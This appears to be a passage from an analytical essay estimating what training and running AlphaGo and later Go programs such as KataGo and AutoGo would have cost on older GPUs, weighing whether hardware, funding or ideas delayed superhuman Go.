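Pricing AlphaGo Lee's match machine requires converting its TPUs into an equivalent number of GPUs. Jouppi and colleagues compared a TPU with the K80 on six networks and state that AlphaGo is one of the two convolutional ones. They don't say which, but it is evidently the one that uses each weight 2,888 times per batch of eight positions, which is 361 times per position, once for every point on a Go board.

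On that network, one TPU was 25.4 times as fast as one K80 chip, so 48 TPUs matched about 1,200 K80 chips. Each K80 card carries two chips and cost $5,000 in late 2014, so the cards alone would have cost about $3 million. With their servers, they would have drawn about 150 kilowatts, compared with under 5 kilowatts for the TPUs. Google does not publish what it paid for its TPUs.

Gaming cards were cheaper. Each K80 chip in Google's servers had a peak of 2.8 trillion FLOP/s. The table is based on the assumption that other cards use the same share of their peak as the K80 did. It compares the result with the central estimate for training AlphaGo Lee over five months at 30% utilisation, and leaves out any extra processors for rollouts.

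| Year and card | Cards for the match | Cost to buy | One week's rent | Cost to buy cards for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008, GTX 280 | 5,500 | $7.2 million | not available | $1.1 million |
| 2010, GTX 580 | 2,200 | $2.5 million | $590,000 | $370,000 |
| 2012, GTX 680 | 1,100 | $1.3 million | about $340,000 | about $190,000 |
| 2014, GTX 980 | 690 | $830,000 | $150,000 | $125,000 |

For this version, the match machine would have cost more than six times as much to buy as the training cards. The training estimate could be off by a factor of five in either direction, so the ratio could be from about 1 to more than 30. In 2008, when a team couldn't rent GPUs from Amazon, the match machine would have taken most of a $10 million budget.

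A smaller machine might have been enough to win. DeepMind published no scaling test for AlphaGo Lee, so outsiders don't know how many of its 48 TPUs it needed. Lee's games gave each player two hours, twice as long as Fan Hui's formal games, so slow hardware would have been less of a handicap. If AlphaGo Lee lost strength as gradually as AlphaGo Fan did between 176 GPUs and 8, a machine with a twentieth of the computing power would have been about 250 Elo points weaker. At 2008 prices, that machine would have cost about $360,000.

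## Evidence and arguments since the 2016 match

Of the strong Go programs that followed AlphaGo, KataGo took the least computation to train. It overtook the best open program of its time after 513 GPU-days, while AlphaGo Fan's final run took almost four times as many. But KataGo's GPUs were far faster and it learned without human games, so it probably needed about ten times as many operations as AlphaGo Fan, or more. No published figure shows a program reaching professional strength with fewer operations than AlphaGo Fan.

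| Program | Year | Learned from | Hardware and time | GPU-days | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| darkforest | 2015 | Human games | 4 K40s, about 2 weeks | 56 | 3 dan amateur without search, 5 dan with it |
| AlphaGo Fan | 2015 | Human games, then self-play | 50 GPUs, about 4 weeks, plus the value network's games | about 1,920 | Beat Fan Hui 5–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | Self-play | TPUs, 40 days for the longer run | about 220,000 (TPU-days, estimate) | A 3-day version beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 |
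| AlphaZero | 2017 | Self-play | 5,000 TPUs, several days | 15,000 (TPU-days) | Won 60 of 100 games against the 3-day AlphaGo Zero |
| ELF OpenGo | 2019 | Self-play | 2,000 V100s, 13 to 14 days | 27,000 | Beat professionals |
| KataGo | 2019 | Self-play | about 27 V100s, 19 days | 513 | Stronger than ELF OpenGo |
| AutoGo | 2026 | Games against KataGo | A few workstation GPUs | about 125 | Disputed by its own maker |

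### darkforest

Facebook's darkforest is the closest comparison, because it appeared within weeks of AlphaGo Fan's match. Tian and Zhu (2015) trained a 12-layer network with 384 filters per layer on one machine with four K40s, as described in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*. It played well after 50 to 60 rounds of 2.56 million positions each. A forward pass takes about 10 billion FLOPs, so the training took about 4×10¹⁸ FLOPs, an eleventh of what AlphaGo's policy network needed to train on human games. The cards ran at about 20% of their peak speed, in line with Nvidia's library tests.

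The best version of Tian and Zhu's program darkforest, without using search, won 73% of its games against Pachi running 100,000 rollouts a move. DeepMind's 12-layer network of 2014 had won 11% against the same opponent. Darkforest ranked 3 dan against people on the KGS server, and 5 dan once Tian and Zhu added tree search, which put it level with the strongest commercial programs. But it had no value network and stayed well short of professionals.

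A team in 2008 could have trained the same network in roughly nine weeks at 30% utilisation on one computer with four GTX 280s, which cost about $4,300.

### What AlphaGo Zero cost

The prices people quote for AlphaGo, usually between $10 million and $35 million, are for AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, nineteen months after the Lee match. It started from random play and trained on the results of its own searches.

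Ryan Carey's 2018 post for AI Impacts traces the $35 million to Hassabis, who gave it as a figure for DeepMind's shared hardware. The final run happens to come to the same amount at the $6.50 an hour that Google charged the public for a TPU. Carey guessed that the run cost Google a tenth of that amount internally, about $3 million, and put the whole project, including earlier experiments, at roughly $10 million.

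Carey uses 1.6×10²³ FLOPs for AlphaGo Zero, about 1,800 times the compute of AlphaGo Fan's final run and 80 times the central estimate for AlphaGo Lee. At the public TPU price per FLOP, AlphaGo Fan's final run would have cost about $19,000 and AlphaGo Lee's about $440,000.

The original AlphaGo, known as AlphaGo Fan, played about six times as many games as the 4.9 million in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. Carey also writes that it needed a tenth as many games as AlphaGo Zero, hundreds of thousands instead of millions, but he leaves out the 30 million games used to train its value network. Those games took little computation because the network ran once per move, while AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move.

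According to Carey, AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the 2016 program, about halfway through its three-day training run. With 2.5 million games of 200 moves, 1,600 evaluations per move and 17 billion FLOPs per evaluation, training to that point took about 1.4×10²² FLOPs. The rest of the run made the program stronger than it needed to be to beat Lee Sedol.

### ELF OpenGo and KataGo

Facebook rebuilt AlphaGo Zero as an open program, ELF OpenGo. After two weeks of training on 2,000 GPUs, it beat professionals, according to *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020). In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) estimates that this run took 74 GPU-years and that training his own program, KataGo, took 1.4. Amazon charged about $3 an hour for a V100 at the time, so renting the GPUs would have cost about $2 million for ELF's run and less than $40,000 for KataGo's.

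Wu's numbers allow a rough count of KataGo's operations. It recorded 241 million training positions, all from the quarter of moves on which it searched fully, so it played about 960 million moves. For most of the run, full searches covered up to 1,000 positions and the others up to 200, an average of 400 per move. The networks grew during training, from 6 blocks of 96 filters to 20 blocks of 256, and an average evaluation took about 6 billion FLOPs. Multiplying the moves, positions per move and FLOPs per evaluation gives 2.5×10²¹ FLOPs. The true figure is lower, perhaps 10²¹, because some games used smaller boards and a search can reuse part of the previous one.

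That is about the central estimate for AlphaGo Lee. The table gives the cost of the self-play programs on older gaming cards, assuming purchased hardware, 30% utilisation and a five-month run. The AlphaGo Fan row covers the two-month run.

| Computation | 2008, GTX 280 | 2010, GTX 580 | 2014, GTX 980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, 8.7×10¹⁹ FLOPs | $120,000 | $41,000 | $14,000 |
| KataGo, at most 2.5×10²¹ | $1.4 million | $460,000 | $155,000 |
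| AlphaGo Zero until it passed AlphaGo Lee, 1.4×10²² | $7.6 million | $2.6 million | $870,000 |
| AlphaGo Zero, whole run, 1.6×10²³ | $88 million | $30 million | $10 million |

KataGo's training continued beyond 513 GPU-days. Its later networks trained for more than 15,000 V100-equivalent GPU-days, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). The compute used to train a Go program is therefore a poor guide to the minimum it needed, because teams tend to keep training while the program keeps improving.

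### Eric Jang's AutoGo

The cheapest recent attempt is by Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who set out to build a strong Go program with modern GPUs and AI coding tools. He told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in May 2026 that he had a donation of about $10,000 in computing. He spent about $4,000 on exploratory research and $3,000 on the final run, which took some 3,000 GPU-hours by his preliminary count.

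The $3,000 paid for a different task from DeepMind's. Jang trained his program by playing it against KataGo, and at the time of the interview he was still checking whether it could learn from scratch. DeepMind had no strong program to train against. According to Jang, whoever gets there first always needs far more computation than the people who catch up later.

The strength of the result is also unclear. In April 2026 Jang counted 80 wins in 104 games against a KataGo network. But a program that trains against one opponent can learn that opponent's weaknesses instead of learning Go, which is how adversarial policies beat KataGo in a 2022 study. On the GitHub page for his *AutoGo* code, Jang now writes that his best model "plays OK but has some bugs", because it misjudges which groups of stones are alive.

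Exploration took 57% of his spending and the final run took 43%, so the whole project cost 2.3 times as much as the final run. That is close to the factor of 2 assumed here for a team with the recipe.

### Which savings a team in 2010 could have made

*Mobile Networks for Computer Go* attributes the improvement from AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero to residual networks, a single network for both policy and value, and the use of search during training.

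In a residual network, each pair of layers adds its output to its input, so corrections reach the early layers directly during the backward pass. Researchers published the idea in December 2015, after the Fan Hui match. Tian and Zhu tried it on Go almost immediately and found that training converged faster. A team in 2010 would not have needed it to train AlphaGo Fan's 13 layers.

Using search during training changes what the policy network learns from. AlphaGo Fan's self-play made every move by the winner more likely, including the bad ones. In an example Jang gave Patel, two nearly equal versions play 100 games of 300 moves and one wins 51. Perhaps a single move in those 30,000 made the difference, and the rest is noise. AlphaGo Zero instead searched at every move and trained the network to match the search's move choices, which gives a useful correction for each position even in a lost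 game.

A team in 2010 had tree search and could have thought of using it to generate training games, as AlphaGo Zero did. But this would not have reduced the computation needed to reach professional strength, because each training move would have required hundreds of network evaluations. The method removed the need for human games and allowed greater strength in the end. A team that only wanted to beat Fan Hui would have done better to train on the KGS records. Jang points out that AlphaGo Zero spent about its first 30 hours catching up with a network trained on human games.

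Most of Wu's savings came from reducing the computation spent on search during training. Each game's result gives the value network only one noisy bit to learn from, so that network benefits from many games, while the policy network benefits from deep searches. KataGo searched deeply on a quarter of its moves and quickly on the rest. Wu noted that AlphaGo Fan had already trained a decent value network on games played without search.

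KataGo also learns to predict who will own each point at the end of the game, which gives the network feedback on where on the board it misjudged the position. This idea of his could have helped AlphaGo Fan directly. It needed no new hardware, so a team in 2010 could have used it, but nobody has measured how many of AlphaGo's 30 million games it would have saved. Jang found that some of KataGo's extra training targets become unnecessary when a program starts from strong play, but he calls his findings a "preliminary vibe guess".

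The other savings come from putting less weight on predicting human moves. Tian and Zhu's best accuracy, 57.3%, took hundreds of rounds of training, several times as many as the network needed to play well. They also trained networks to predict the next two or three moves instead of one, which raised the win rate against Pachi at 10,000 rollouts by 10 to 15 percentage points. Their network trained faster and played better on 75,000 professional games than on 145,000 KGS games, so the smaller supply of KGS games in 2008 looks like less of a handicap.

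Training on human games for as long as DeepMind did in 2014, with 128 filters instead of 192 throughout, would reduce the final run from 8.7×10¹⁹ to about 2×10¹⁹ FLOPs. Nobody has tested whether the resulting program would beat a professional, and its value network might be weaker. Even if it would win, AlphaGo Fan's final run used only about four times the minimum compute, so DeepMind's choices explain little of the gap between 2008 and 2015.

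### The case that hardware was the barrier

In *Conversation with an AI Researcher* (2017), Jeff Kaufman reported the views of an unnamed researcher at a major industry laboratory, who thought that hardware and data were almost the only constraints on machine learning. The researcher thought that people in the mid-1950s, if given the hardware and data of 2017, would have reached the field's 2017 state in ten to twenty years. The researcher said AlphaGo could not have happened earlier "because the hardware wasn't there yet", and that on academic budgets it would have taken nearly the ten years that people expected. In the researcher's view, a company achieved it sooner by putting far more engineers and hardware on the problem than anyone had before.

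The claim about hardware holds for AlphaGo Zero. Its full training run would have cost $88 million on 2008 graphics cards and $30 million on 2010 ones, sums that only a national project might have spent. The claim does not hold for AlphaGo Fan, which would have cost $120,000 to train in 2008. AlphaGo Lee falls between them, at about $1.1 million.

The researcher's account is also somewhat inconsistent. If a large budget could have produced AlphaGo earlier, then the hardware existed and the question is how large the budget had to be in each year. The part about academia is more convincing. A research grant could have covered the unaided final run by 2010, but a project that had to find the method would have needed about $200,000 for cards that year and far more for salaries.

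For MIT FutureTech, Brown and Fogelson extend the argument to 70 years of AI. They estimate what a modern model would have cost on old hardware and point out that many of the ideas were old. Shannon predicted text from statistics in 1948, Rosenblatt built the perceptron in 1957, and researchers found early versions of backpropagation several times before it came into general use in the 1980s. In 1990 Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr, veterans of the field, blamed slow computers for keeping networks small.

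As the Titan calculation showed, the price of a modern language model does not show when AlphaGo became affordable. Brown and Fogelson's own figures suggest that increased spending mattered more than cheaper hardware. They estimate that investment in notable models grew 1.5-fold a year until 2012 and 4.3-fold a year afterwards, far faster than efficiency improved. AlphaGo Fan came three years into the second period and used 185 times as much computation as AlexNet, and cheaper hardware can explain only a small part of that increase.

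Brown and Fogelson have a second argument that does fit Go. They write that cheaper computing would have produced good results sooner, and that those results would have shown which ideas were worth pursuing and attracted researchers and money. On this view, the price of the final run matters less than the price of a casual experiment. Clark and Storkey, for example, changed their design in 2014 to avoid a month of training on one card. Researchers who work that way would not tie up a four-card machine for nine weeks on a hunch. Hardware may therefore have delayed AlphaGo by discouraging researchers from trying such experiments, even if a determined team could have paid for the training.

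### The case that money and attention were the barrier

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, published *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016) just before the Lee Sedol match. It is a careful early analysis of how much AlphaGo's success depended on resources. Brundage argued that observers should account for the hardware, data and effort behind AlphaGo before calling it a major advance in algorithms.

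He pointed out that Crazy Stone used no GPUs, and that he could find no earlier program that ran on more than about 36 CPUs, a small fraction of AlphaGo's cluster. He wrote that AlphaGo with one GPU was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone. He also counted 15 to 20 people at DeepMind and one or two at Facebook, which made DeepMind's effort closer in scale to Deep Blue or Watson than to anything else in computer Go.

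The single-GPU result is weaker evidence than it seems that AlphaGo's strength depended on massive computing resources. That version would still have won roughly four in five games against Crazy Stone, and in DeepMind's scaling test, adding just one more GPU put AlphaGo about 800 Elo points ahead of Crazy Stone. The cluster mainly improved AlphaGo's odds against Fan Hui.

His point about effort fits the yearly costs better. DeepMind's advantage over Tian and Zhu came partly from having 50 GPUs to their 4, but also from having people to build the self-play pipeline and the value network. darkforest lacked both because its two developers had not built them. The computation for those two stages and the value network's games came to about 4×10¹⁹ FLOPs, which would have cost a Facebook-sized company almost nothing.

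Brundage also doubted that the win came a decade early. He knew of no rigorous survey of experts, and the opinions he collected did not agree:

- Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, had expected about ten more years.
- Michael Bowling, whose team essentially solved a form of poker, gave superhuman Go at most five years when Brundage asked him in 2015.
- At a gathering of game-AI experts about a year before the win, participants generally agreed that Google or another company could speed Go up with a concerted effort.
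- Hiroshi Yamashita, extrapolating in 2011 from the progress of Go programs, predicted superhuman play in four years, which Brundage counted as one year off.

The third opinion is the most informative because it was given before the event and was that effort was what was missing. But it is known only from one person's account of a meeting, and Brundage had argued publicly against Coulom's pessimism, so he had some interest in finding others who agreed with him.

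Brundage belongs only partly on this side of the dispute. He thought that nobody could have built a superhuman Go program 10 or 20 years earlier, even with AlphaGo's algorithms. He is plainly right about 20 years earlier. The first computer to reach a trillion FLOP/s did so at the end of 1996, and even at that speed AlphaGo Fan's final run would have taken almost three years. Ten years earlier is a closer call, since Nvidia had only just announced CUDA in 2006 and the hardware for the final run still cost about $380,000 in 2007. Fan Hui was also a weaker player than Lee Sedol, and for a program at AlphaGo Lee's level, Brundage's doubt about 2006 is reasonable.

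### What DeepMind says

In his March 2026 essay for the match's tenth anniversary, DeepMind's Hassabis attributes the early win mostly to methods, namely deep neural networks combined with search and reinforcement learning, an approach he says DeepMind pioneered. He calls the win a sign that "we now had the techniques" to begin on real scientific problems. He does not discuss computing costs. He says AlphaGo played hundreds of thousands of games against itself, but its value network required 30 million or more.

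The founder had reason to stress ideas over budgets in an anniversary essay, but the timing of the research somewhat supports his explanation. Researchers published the methods for training deep networks between 2010 and 2012. DeepMind's 12-layer Go network followed in December 2014, and Fan Hui lost to AlphaGo ten months later. This sequence began with the discovery that a deep network could predict more than half of expert moves. Four GTX 280s could have trained that network in six or seven weeks in 2008, but nobody had yet shown that a network of that depth would train. That was no longer true after 2012, but two more years passed before anyone published a Go network of that size.
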